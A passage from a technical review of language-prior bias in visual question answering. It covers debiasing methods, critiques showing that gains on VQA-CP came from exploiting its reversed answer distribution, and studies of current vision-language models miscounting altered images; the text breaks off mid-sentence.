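The methods so far act on language. Another line of work assumed that models fall back on the prior because their training doesn't indicate which part of the image an answer should come from. One remedy is to train the model's attention weights to match the regions people consider relevant. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Taking a HINT*, using human attention maps for about 6% of the VQA data. People had made the maps by sharpening parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. UpDown scored 39.37 on VQA-CP v2 with this attention supervision and 39.49 without it.

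Selvaraju and colleagues' explanation is that attention comes early in the network, and the later layers can still ignore what it selects. When they hid regions one at a time and recorded the effect on the answer, the attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with these effects. A measure based on gradients reached 0.48. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, write this kind of measure as

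S(a,v) = Σₖ ∂P(a|V,Q) / ∂vₖ

where v is the vector of one image region and vₖ is the k-th number in it. Each term is the rate at which the probability of answer a changes with one of those numbers, and S(a,v) adds them up. A region with a high S has a strong influence on the answer, at least for small changes to its vector.

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) applies this to the correct answer, using the model's raw score instead of the probability. It ranks the regions by S and compares the order with the human one. The loss adds up the differences in S over all pairs of regions that are in the wrong order:

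L(HINT) = Σ |S(a,v′) − S(a,v)| + λ · L(answer)

Here v is the region that people consider more important, and v′ is the one the network ranks above it. Minimizing this loss changes the whole network, including the layers after attention. The score on VQA-CP v2 rose to 46.73, and using maps for only 1.5% of the data gave a gain of about 5 points. The rank correlation between the network's region importance and human region importance also rose, but only from −0.09 to 0.18.

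Wu and Mooney noticed that a model can be sensitive to the right region and still answer wrongly. Asked what a man is eating, UpDown relied on the banana in his hand but answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training. Their method, SCR (self-critical reasoning), therefore has two steps. It first picks six candidate regions and requires at least one of them to influence the correct answer as much as any region outside the set. It then takes the most influential candidate, v*, and lowers its influence on up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one:

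L(critical) = Σ w(a) · [S(a,v*) − S(correct,v*)]

The weight w(a) is small when a wrong answer means nearly the same as the right one, as with "cow" and "cattle".

SCR scored 49.45 on VQA-CP v2 with candidate regions taken from written human explanations. It scored 48.47 with regions that merely matched nouns in the question and answer, so the method hardly needed human guidance. The first step alone reached 47.8, which was most of the gain. Wu and Mooney also counted how often a model gave a wrong answer that v* influenced more than it did the right one. This fell from 35.5% of test questions to 19.6%, which suggests the method worked as intended, but some fall was to be expected because the training loss penalises much the same quantity. Later experiments obtained similar accuracy gains by using random regions in HINT and SCR.

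### Changing the example or subtracting the prior

A counterfactual version of a training example shows what should happen if a crucial part were missing. Chen and colleagues generated such examples automatically, in a method they called CSS (Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing). Take the question "What color is the man's tie?" with a photograph of a green tie:

1. CSS selects objects whose names resemble nouns in the question or answer.
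2. Among these, it uses S(a,v) to find the ones with the most influence on the correct answer, here the tie.
3. It masks them and keeps the question.
4. It gives the model only the influential objects. Any correct answer that the model predicts from them is no longer correct for the masked image, so the new label is in effect "not green".

For about half of the examples, CSS instead masks an influential word in the question, such as "tie". The method is based on the assumptions that it can identify the content the answer depends on, and that training on examples without that content will make the model use it when it is present.

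CSS raised the accuracy of LMH on VQA-CP v2 from 52.45 to 58.95, the highest published score at the time, but raised that of plain UpDown only from 39.68 to 41.16. If the masked images had taught models in general to use the visible object, UpDown should have improved more. Chen and colleagues also reported that the objects with the most influence on the answer became more relevant to the question, but they measured relevance with the same name-similarity measure that CSS uses to choose which objects to mask.

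Niu and colleagues object that generating new examples always changes the prior in the training data, while VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model can learn from a skewed prior without following it. The masked examples do pair familiar questions with the usual answer preceded by "not", so they weaken the link between question and answer even if the model learns nothing from the masking.

Their own method leaves the training data alone and makes the correction at test time. They argue that RUBi and LMH, by removing the question-only branch, discard useful context, such as that the answer must be a colour, along with the harmful bias. Counterfactual VQA keeps the branch. The model computes three scores for each answer, z(q) from the question alone, z(v) from the image alone and z(k) from both together. One of its two ways of combining them is

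h = log σ(z(q) + z(v) + z(k))

For the final choice, it subtracts what h would have been with no information from the image:

final score = h(z(q), z(v), z(k)) − h(z(q), c, c)

The constant c is the same for every answer and stands for the missing information. In the language of causal inference, the first term is the total effect of the question and image on the answer, and the subtraction removes the question's direct effect.

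As a small example, suppose the image shows a green banana and c and z(v) are 0. The question gives z(q) = 2 for yellow and −2 for green, and the image adds z(k) = 1 for green and 0 for yellow. The combined scores are −0.13 for yellow and −1.31 for green, so an ordinary model would answer "yellow". Subtracting the scores without the image, −0.13 for yellow and −2.13 for green, leaves 0 for yellow and 0.81 for green, so the answer is "green".

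The subtraction assumes that the prior contributes separately to the score and that blanking out everything else isolates this contribution. It also favours unexpected answers. In the example, h can never exceed 0, so yellow can never score above 0.13, however clearly the image shows a yellow banana. Yellow therefore wins only if the image adds almost nothing to the score of any other colour. Accuracy on VQA v2 was nevertheless 63.54, slightly above UpDown's 63.48.

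On VQA-CP v2 the score rose to 53.55. The same trained network without the question branch or the subtraction scored 47.29, so the correction at test time contributed about 6 points. The correction also raised RUBi's score from 47.11 to 54.69. The result depended on the choice of c. With a different base model, a constant c gave 55.05, but values of c that followed the training set's answer frequencies gave 38.06, slightly less than that model scored without debiasing. Contrastive decoding, a family of corrections for current models, later reused the idea of subtracting a prediction made without the image.

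### Why the gains looked convincing

The published results appear below, each with the score of the model the method started from. "Other" covers answers that are neither yes/no nor numbers, such as colours, objects and sports.

| Method (starting model) | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA (SAN) | 24.96 → 31.30 | 38.35 → 57.99 | 21.74 → 22.14 | 52.02 → 48.24 |
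| Adversarial regularization (UpDown) | 39.74 → 41.17 | 42.27 → 65.49 | 46.05 → 35.48 | 63.48 → 62.75 |
| RUBi (its own baseline) | 38.46 → 47.11 | 42.85 → 68.65 | 43.20 → 43.18 | 63.10 → 61.16 |
| LMH (UpDown) | 39.74 → 52.01 | 42.27 → 72.58 | 46.05 → 46.97 | 63.48 → 56.35 |
| HINT (UpDown) | 39.49 → 46.73 | 45.21 → 67.27 | 42.98 → 45.88 | 62.85 → 63.38 |
| SCR (UpDown) | 39.7 → 49.45 | 42.7 → 72.36 | 46.1 → 48.02 | 63.5 → 62.2 |
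| CSS (LMH) | 52.45 → 58.95 | 69.81 → 84.37 | 45.54 → 48.21 | 61.64 → 59.91 |
| Counterfactual VQA (UpDown) | 39.74 → 53.55 | 42.27 → 91.15 | 46.05 → 44.97 | 63.48 → 63.54 |

Researchers had good reasons to take these gains seriously. VQA-CP is designed so that following the training prior lowers the score, and a higher score therefore seemed to require better use of the image. Losses on VQA v2 were mostly small, and Cadene and colleagues regarded them as a normal result of giving up a shortcut that still works there. HINT had no such loss, and its developers presented it as the first method to avoid one. The ensemble methods also had support from outside VQA. When Clark and colleagues used the method behind LMH on a reading test with misleading sentences added to the passages, the score rose from 42.54 to 51.84.

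The two middle columns show that every method gained 14 to 49 points on yes/no questions, but none gained as much as 3 points on "other" questions, such as the colour of the banana. All the starting models except LMH were below chance on yes/no questions, so a model could gain the first several points just by no longer following the old prior, without getting better at using the image.

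## How debiasing methods raised benchmark scores without better use of the image

HINT and SCR train a model to rely on the image regions that matter for an answer. If this is how they raise accuracy, training a model to rely on the wrong regions should remove the gain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tried this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, and the gain hardly changed.

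### Guidance towards the wrong regions

Their experiment was a negative control, a run that removes or scrambles the supposed active ingredient to see whether the effect remains. They started with UpDown models that had already trained in the ordinary way and fine-tuned them with HINT or SCR. Both methods need a score for the importance of each region, and Shrestha and colleagues supplied four versions:

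- scores from people, based on attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR
- "irrelevant" scores, equal to 1 minus the human score, so that the most important region becomes the least important
- random numbers between 0 and 1 that stay fixed during training
- random numbers that change on every pass through the data

The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over five runs.

| Importance scores | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
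|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Changing random | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

Every version raised test accuracy by eight or nine points. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method. Weak tests can miss a real difference, but the averages here lie within 0.2 points of each other. Any two versions of a method were also both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the test questions, so they seem to improve accuracy on mostly the same questions.

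Training accuracy, meanwhile, fell by 8 to 14 points. Learning to use the image better would not obviously make a model worse at the questions it trained on. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT and SCR act as regularisers, which keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The model then loses some of the training prior, which helps on VQA-CP's test set. On VQA v2, where the prior still holds, the same fine-tuning with human scores lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 for both methods.

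If that is the explanation, a regulariser that has nothing to do with image regions should work about as well. Shrestha and colleagues tried this one:

L = L(answer) + λ · L(zero)

L(answer) is the usual loss, and L(zero) is the same loss with the target for every answer, including the correct one, set to zero. Adding L(zero) for a fixed 1% of the training questions brought test accuracy to 48.9. L(zero) pushes down each answer's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that answer, so it pushes nine times as hard on an answer at 0.9 as on one at 0.1. It therefore has the strongest effect on the model's most probable answers. On VQA-CP, these are often common in training and rare in the test, which may explain the gain.

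The gains were almost all on yes/no questions. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a model improves simply by answering "no" less often. HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41.1 to 65.2 with human scores and to 67.2 with irrelevant ones. Human guidance did have a small benefit that doesn't show in the equal totals. On questions with answers other than yes/no or numbers, SCR reached 48.0 with human scores and 45.1 with random ones, but UpDown reached 47.2 with no guidance.

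Human guidance also slightly changed what the models relied on. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant according to people. By this measure, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random scores, so the training moved the models towards the right regions, but it did not improve overall accuracy.

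This shows that the right regions did not cause the gain in these experiments, but not that guidance can never work. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the methods had not been tested fairly. UpDown receives only an object detector's output, not the image itself, and in their experiments on GQA that output contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector mislabels a cow as a rock, guidance towards that region teaches the model to answer "cow" when its input indicates a rock.

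Reich and Schultz therefore added the missing objects to the training data and checked that every highlighted region had the right content. They tested on a split of GQA built like VQA-CP and separately analyzed the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. On these questions, HINT raised UpDown's accuracy from 62.54 to 64.17, SCR raised it to 64.34, and VisFIS, a newer method that combines several such losses, raised it to 68.84. With the usual uncorrected training data, HINT lowered accuracy by about a point and SCR barely changed it. So guidance can help when the relevant content is present in the model's input, but HINT and SCR gained about two points, much less than either gains on VQA-CP when guided by random numbers.

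### Why inverting the prior works on VQA-CP

It is unusual for a model to do better on new questions because it fits its training data less well. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, explained this by the way VQA-CP divides its questions, which makes the answer distributions in training and test approximately the inverse of each other. For yes/no questions, this comes about as follows:

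1. The questions come from VQA v2, whose paired images make "yes" and "no" about equally likely.
2. VQA-CP keeps all questions of one type with the same answer on one side of the split. For a given type, the "no" group might go to training.
3. Since there were about as many "yes" questions to begin with, the test set now has mostly "yes" for that type.
4. With only two possible answers, knowing which one is usually wrong is as useful as knowing which one is usually right. A model can therefore do well by giving the answer that was rare in training.

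Suppose the separation is incomplete, so that 90% of the training answers are "no" and 90% of the test answers are "yes". A program that guesses at random with the training frequencies answers "yes" 10% of the time and is right in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Now suppose it guesses each answer in proportion to 1 divided by the number of times that answer occurs in training. With 100 training answers, the weights are 1/10 for "yes" and 1/90 for "no", so the program answers "yes" 90% of the time and is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

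Teney and colleagues ran both programs on VQA-CP v2. Both use no image and read only the first few words of the question. The ordinary guesser scored 25.87 on yes/no questions, and the inverted one scored 83.25. On number questions, the inverted guesser chose only among 1, 2 and 3 and scored 49.30. The best published results in their comparison were 72.78 on yes/no questions and 31.12 on number questions, from two versions of the ensemble method by Clark and colleagues.

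On the remaining questions it scored 0.02. Even if a program knows that a banana is probably not yellow, many other colours are possible, and a random guess among them will rarely be right. This is why published gains were large on yes/no questions and small on questions about colours, objects and sports.

The same trick also raises a trained model's score. Teney and colleagues took an ordinary UpDown model and always replaced its highest-scoring answer with the second-highest. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98 to 82.44. Accuracy on questions about colours, objects and sports fell by about half, from 43.95 to 22.26, but the overall score rose from 38.82 to 40.61.

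A very high yes/no score on VQA-CP is therefore suspicious. UpDown gets about 79% of yes/no questions right when they have the same statistics as its training data, where the prior helps it. A model that merely stopped using the prior should do no better than this on VQA-CP, where the prior is reversed. Counterfactual VQA, which is built on UpDown, scored 91.15%, so it probably benefited from the reversal.

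### Three practices that concealed the problem

Teney and colleagues identified three habits in work on VQA-CP that may have kept researchers from noticing the effect of inversion sooner. One was using knowledge of how the split was made. Some methods take a question's opening words as an explicit input, though VQA-CP uses these words to sort the questions. Others penalise agreement between the question and the usual answer, which raises scores because that link is reversed in the test.

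Researchers also tuned methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set with a different prior from the training set. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) surveyed 16 methods in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* and found that 14 had been tuned this way.

The remaining habit was retraining the model for the in-domain check, which measures accuracy on questions with the same statistics as the training data. Researchers retrained the model on VQA v2 and tested it there to show that a method had not damaged ordinary performance. But VQA v2 has more balanced answers, so a method that inverts the training prior has much less to invert and does less harm to the retrained model than to the original.

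To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues built a simple debiasing method, the random-image regulariser. It gives UpDown a second copy of each training question with an image taken from another question, and penalises the model for giving the original answer. In principle, this teaches the model not to answer without visual evidence. But if "no" is the right answer to 90% of the questions of some type, 90% of the penalties for that type fall on "no", so the model can also reduce the loss by avoiding the most common answer. The researchers also held out 8,000 training questions to test the same model in-domain without retraining it.

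| | VQA-CP v2 test | In-domain, same model | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| UpDown, top answer discarded | 40.61 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| Random-image regulariser, weight 5 | 51.15 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| Random-image regulariser, weight 12 | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 |
| Inverted guessing | 31.81 | 24.35 | 27.52 |

With a weight of 12, the regulariser scored 55.37 on the test set, higher than every published method in the comparison. This was a gain of 16.5 points, but the model lost 10.5 points in-domain. The usual check on VQA v2 would have shown a loss of only 2.7 points, which most readers would accept for a gain that large. On yes/no questions, the model scored 83.89 on the reversed test and 64.22 in-domain, as one would expect if it had learned to favour answers that were rare in training.

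### Deliberate design and unwitting selection

Teney and colleagues present VQA-CP as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some of their language is harsh, as when they write that the three practices amount to "subtly cheating". But they also say that methods exploit the split "either by design or inadvertently", so some of the researchers may not have done it on purpose.

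The inverted guesser deliberately exploits the split as a demonstration. LMH also exploits it by design, though in a weaker sense, because its bias model consists of the answer frequencies for each question type and so targets the same variable that defines the split. Clark and colleagues openly presented their method as a way to avoid a known bias. The objection is to treating the resulting score as evidence of better grounding in general.

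HINT and SCR differ in that their losses don't refer to question types or the test distribution. Such methods could still benefit from the reversal through hyperparameter selection alone. If a team tries twenty combinations of learning rate, loss weight and stopping time, it might keep the one with the highest test score. Settings that weaken or reverse the training prior score highest on VQA-CP, so the team will tend to choose one of them regardless of what the method was meant to do. This can happen unintentionally, and the usual results would not reveal it.

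Si and colleagues measured how the choice of stopping time affected the scores of SSL, a debiasing method that trains on mismatched images and questions. On their own tests with rare answers, SSL beat UpDown by 0.24 points when they used the test data to decide when to stop training. It fell 1.18 points below UpDown when they used in-domain questions instead, as anyone who did not know the test distribution would have to.

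Even rewording the training questions can produce large gains. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, moved the opening words of each training question to the end, so that "what color is the flower?" became "the flower what color is?", and then tested with normal questions. LXMERT, a model pretrained on roughly 9 million image-text pairs, rose from 43.29 to 53.66 on VQA-CP v2 without any debiasing method. Again, most of the gain was on yes/no questions. A model that received no image, and so could not have made better use of it, also improved, from 21.37 to 27.80 overall and from 12.14 to 39.32 on number questions. Moving the opening words presumably made it harder to learn their link to the answer, which VQA-CP reverses.

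### Gains that held

Some gains held up under closer testing. Teney and colleagues recommended evaluating only on questions whose answers are not yes/no or numbers, because guessing rarely succeeds on them. They reported results for three methods that Teney had earlier developed with others, trained and tested on these questions alone. Gradient supervision, which learns from counterfactual examples, raised accuracy from 43.33 to 44.70 on the reversed test and from 54.74 to 56.10 in-domain. A method that only inverted the prior should have lost accuracy in-domain, so this gain, though small, is hard to explain as an artefact of the split. Unshuffling, another of the three methods, gained 4.73 points on the reversed test and lost 0.76 in-domain.

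At a moderate weight of 4, the random-image regulariser gained 1.99 points on the reversed test but lost 2.25 in-domain. Teney and colleagues thought the gain at this mild setting might reflect a real improvement in generalisation. The evidence is weaker than for gradient supervision, since the model lost about as much as it gained. Teney and colleagues also pointed out that most published methods had been tuned for the overall score, which yes/no and number questions dominate, so the published results may understate how well the methods could do on harder questions.

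They did not recommend abandoning VQA-CP. They still considered it one of several useful benchmarks, provided that researchers follow some rules:

- Test the same trained model on the reversed test and on 8,000 questions held out from the training data.
- Concentrate on questions with answers other than yes/no and numbers.
- Find out where an improvement comes from, as Shrestha and colleagues had done for HINT and SCR.
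- Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and average small differences over several runs.

### Tests without a reversed prior

Three later benchmarks avoid the reversal by leaving the training data unchanged and testing on cases where a shortcut fails. Without the reversal, a method gains nothing by assuming that answers common in training will be rare in the test.

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* The benchmark tests models on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, whose statistics differ from those of the training data. They grouped GQA's questions by type and subject, so questions about the colour of roses would form one group and those about violets another. They kept the groups whose answers were unevenly distributed and divided each group's answers into frequent and rare. An answer counts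 as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For roses, "blue" would be a rare answer. The benchmark also has a validation set with rare answers, so researchers don't have to tune on the test set.

UpDown scored 49.1 on frequent answers and 42.1 on rare ones. RUBi lowered the score on rare answers to 35.7, and learned-mixin lowered it to 32.2. Kervadec and colleagues used learned-mixin instead of LMH because it did better on GQA. The debiasing methods narrowed the gap between frequent and rare answers by making the model worse at both, so preventing a model from learning frequent patterns evidently doesn't teach it to recognise rare ones. When the researchers kept RUBi's question-only branch at test time instead of removing it, accuracy on rare answers returned to 42.1.

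VQA-CE consists of the 63,298 counterexamples from *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, which are validation questions on which simple rules mined from the training data all fail. One rule gives the answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the matching training questions, but wrong for a picture with a racket in which the question is about the soccer field in the background. Because the rule also depends on the image, a method that only weakens the link between question and answer may not correct it.

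The debiasing methods had little effect on these questions. LMH with CSS gained 19 points on VQA-CP but only 0.45 on VQA-CE, and it lost almost 10 points on the full validation set. The random-image regulariser did best, with a gain of 0.50 and almost no loss overall. LfF, a general method not designed for VQA-CP, gained 0.36, although it had shown no gain on VQA-CP.

For VQA-VS, Si and colleagues built nine test sets, each with answers that are rare for a different cue, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. LMH gained 0.93 points over UpDown on the question-type set, which tests the bias it targets. It was almost unchanged on two sets based only on objects and lost accuracy on the other six. When Si and colleagues gave LMH a bias model trained on whole questions, it improved on most of the sets that involve keywords but got worse on the question-type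 set. Each version helped mainly with the shortcut that its bias model captured. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a wider comparison in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. The methods they tested could not handle several forms of bias at once and depended heavily on the data used for tuning.

The table shows changes in accuracy relative to UpDown. The first column is rounded because the studies report slightly different baselines. A dash means that the studies give no comparable result.

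| | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CE | VQA-VS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4 | −6.4 | −1.7 | – |
| LMH (learned-mixin on GQA-OOD) | +12 | −9.9 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| LMH with CSS | +19 | – | +0.5 | – |
| SSL | +16 | – | – | −1.2 |
| Random-image regulariser | +16 | – | +0.5 | – |
| Pretrained model (ViLBERT on VQA-CE, LXMERT elsewhere) | +6 | +7.7 | +5.3 | +6.9 |

On VQA-CP, the pretrained model scores below four of the five debiasing methods, but on each of the other tests it scores well above every debiasing method included. Debiasing had plenty of room to improve results on VQA v2 and the version of GQA used here. Although both are already partly balanced, which may leave less bias to correct, the models still did much worse on the rare cases than on ordinary questions.

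### What pretraining changed

ViLBERT and LXMERT learn from large collections of images with text before they train on a VQA dataset. Better visual information is one plausible reason they do better on rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues tested a model that received the correct list of objects from GQA's annotations instead of a detector's output. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant as they restricted the test to rarer answers, while every other model's accuracy fell steeply. This suggests that the other models relied on priors at least partly because their vision was poor, as Hudson and Manning had suspected.

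But pretraining did not remove the problem. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained ViLBERT and a newer model, ALBEF, on one VQA dataset and tested them on others. Every model did worse on a new dataset than a model trained on that dataset. The smallest gap was 5.3 points, and the largest were on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. Pretraining on images with text improved accuracy in almost all of these tests, but sometimes by no more than it improved in-domain accuracy.

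Automatic scoring accounted for some of the loss. It gave models no credit for "table" if the expected answer was "on table", and human judges rated accuracy up to 33.5 points higher. Under human judgment, the gap between familiar and new datasets narrowed but did not close. The errors also reflected old priors. After training on the Visual Genome dataset, ViLBERT answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, even if he was wearing no head protection.

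Pretraining raised generative ALBEF's score on VQA-CP from 36.6 to 49.6, but this was still 22.5 points below its score on VQA v2. For Counterfactual VQA, the gap between the two benchmarks was only 9.9 points. Agrawal and colleagues took this to mean that modelling the language bias helps more than pretraining. This reading is doubtful, because a method that benefits from a reversed prior will also show a small gap, and almost all of Counterfactual VQA's gain on VQA-CP was on yes/no questions.

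More recent models do far better on the counterexamples. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan et al., 2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, Google's vision-language model, on VQA v2. The fine-tuned model scored 86.29 on the ordinary validation set and 71.73 on VQA-CE, where UpDown had scored 33.91 and a model without the image 11.59. Most of its correct answers on VQA-CE must therefore depend on the image somehow, although the model may still use cues that the mined rules do not cover. Pretraining alone was not enough, since PaliGemma scored only 30.68 on VQA-CE before fine-tuning. Wrongly formatted answers may explain part of that low score, as the model also scored just 54.42 on the ordinary questions.

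Huang and colleagues also report a score of 86.21 on VQA-CP, almost the same as on the ordinary validation set. But they trained PaliGemma on VQA v2, and VQA-CP rearranges the same questions. Its test set includes many questions from the VQA v2 training data, and its prior is reversed only for a model trained on VQA-CP's own training set. The score therefore doesn't measure how well PaliGemma handles a changed prior. The same fine-tuned model scored 49.82 on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make a model fail.

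## What current models do when an image is atypical or missing

When Goyal and colleagues tried to balance the VQA dataset, their workers often could not find a photograph of a banana that wasn't yellow. Researchers can now use image generators to make conflict items for almost any familiar object. In a conflict item, the image contradicts the answer favored by a model's language prior. Researchers have used these items to test models far stronger than those of the VQA-CP years.

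### Five-legged animals and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made conflict items about seven kinds of subject. For animals, they worked as follows:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can produce images, drew each animal from the side.
3. The same model added one leg to each picture.
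4. People checked the results and kept one clear image per animal, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

They altered the logos of car and shoe brands in a similar way, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. For flags, chess positions and game boards, they wrote code that changed a single element, such as a star, a chess piece or a row of squares. They also redrew optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and made grids in which one cell breaks the pattern.

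The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first answered questions about unaltered versions of the images, and all scored 100%. On the test images they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding pattern.

| Task | Average accuracy of the five models |
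|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.12% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Elements of logos | 6.13% |
| Stars and stripes of flags | 9.25% |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a grid | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% |

The overall average needs some adjustment because half of the optical illusions were in their original form, where the famous answer is right. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%, and using that figure lowers the average for all seven tasks to about 13%. The grids do not test knowledge of the world, since the misleading pattern is in the picture itself.

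Some of the errors must also come from poor perception. The models did much worse on car logos (0.44%), which often appear small, than on shoe logos (17.57%). People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the test are not trivial for them either.

When Vo and colleagues removed the background or made it look unfamiliar, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers, which give the usual number, fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The familiar setting had evidently prompted many of the wrong answers. But accuracy rose by only 21 points while the share of expected answers fell by 41. Other wrong answers made up the difference, so models often miscounted even when they stopped recalling the usual number.

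Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, improved accuracy marginally, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas did not help. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 40%, then declined. The decline may not mean that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because models may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them. When o4-mini was given tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025.

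### The same failure in models from 2026

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which counting itself should rarely be difficult. They made 554 pairs of images with Nano-Banana, a Google image generator. Each pair shows a familiar subject once with its usual number of some part and once with a different number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The rest of the picture stays the same, and most of the numbers are small.

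Twenty-five people saw each image for a few seconds and chose among four answers. Their majority vote was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. A single person would presumably do somewhat worse, but people found the altered images about as easy as the normal ones.

The 16 models in the study averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They included two commercial models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, scored highest on altered images, at 64.6%.

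When the models answered wrongly on altered images, they gave the subject's usual number 77% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce it about a third of the time. When the edit removed a part, as with a three-legged dog, the models gave the usual number for 64–67% of images, compared with 22–36% when it added parts. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. Counting difficulty also played a part, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

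These scores are much higher than the 17% that Vo and colleagues found, but the difference does not measure progress, because the images are different and guessing among four answer options would score about 25%. The main results also come from models with reasoning turned off. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open-weight models, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points. They did not do this for the two commercial models, whose users would often have reasoning on, so the size of the failure in the strongest current systems remains uncertain.

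### Recognising the subject instead of counting

Unlike in the VQA experiments, the words of the question do not seem to be the main cause of these errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. Recognising the parrot in the picture is enough for the model to give the usual number of wings or legs. Vo and colleagues did find that adding a subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" above the logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

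This failure differs slightly from the language prior, P(A|Q), which depends only on the question. A model asked how many legs "this animal" has needs the image to choose between two and four. It uses the image to identify a bird, then answers from what it learned about birds instead of counting the legs shown. VQA models took a similar shortcut when they answered "tennis" because the picture contained a racket. Such a model would do badly on the normal images without the picture, so a blind baseline would make it look well grounded.

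Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The models' accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, while people, who already counted correctly, stayed at about 98%. The small gain suggests that a strong prior is not the models' only problem. Five-legged pumas are so rare that, by Bayes' rule, a careful reasoner who took the pictures for ordinary photographs might trust its knowledge of pumas over its own count, and suspect that it had mistaken a shadow or the tail for a leg. If that were the models' only problem, being told about the alterations should have changed most of their answers.

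Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which supports the idea that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. The gain may understate the effect, because a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal even when the rest is blurred.

### Correct about the evidence, wrong in the answer

A wrong count leaves open whether the model noticed the extra leg. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, approached this by asking models about the evidence separately from the final answer. Their task was to fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The text alone suggests "volleyball". The researchers asked:

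- whether the picture shows soccer at all
- whether the women are playing soccer, and the men volleyball
- whether the women are playing volleyball, and the men soccer

The right answers are "yes" to the first two items and "no" to the last. Fang and colleagues then compared two sets of captions that a model had completed wrongly without the image. After seeing the image, the model kept its wrong word in one set and corrected it in the other. Four models answered the questions about soccer well in both sets, but they rejected the false statements in only 16–30% of cases when they had kept the wrong word, compared with 53–61% when they had corrected it.

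In most of the uncorrected cases, then, the models were inconsistent about the evidence. They agreed that the women were playing soccer and also that they were playing volleyball. A general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern, and Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their own test because VLMs have this tendency. It may also have inflated another result from Vo and colleagues. Their five models answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" correctly for every original image but for only 25.11% of the altered ones. The correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and always "no" for the altered images.

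The more telling cases are those in which a model answered every question about the evidence correctly, including the ones that call for "no", and still completed the caption wrongly. Fang and colleagues related these failures to the strength of the model's expectation, which they measured as

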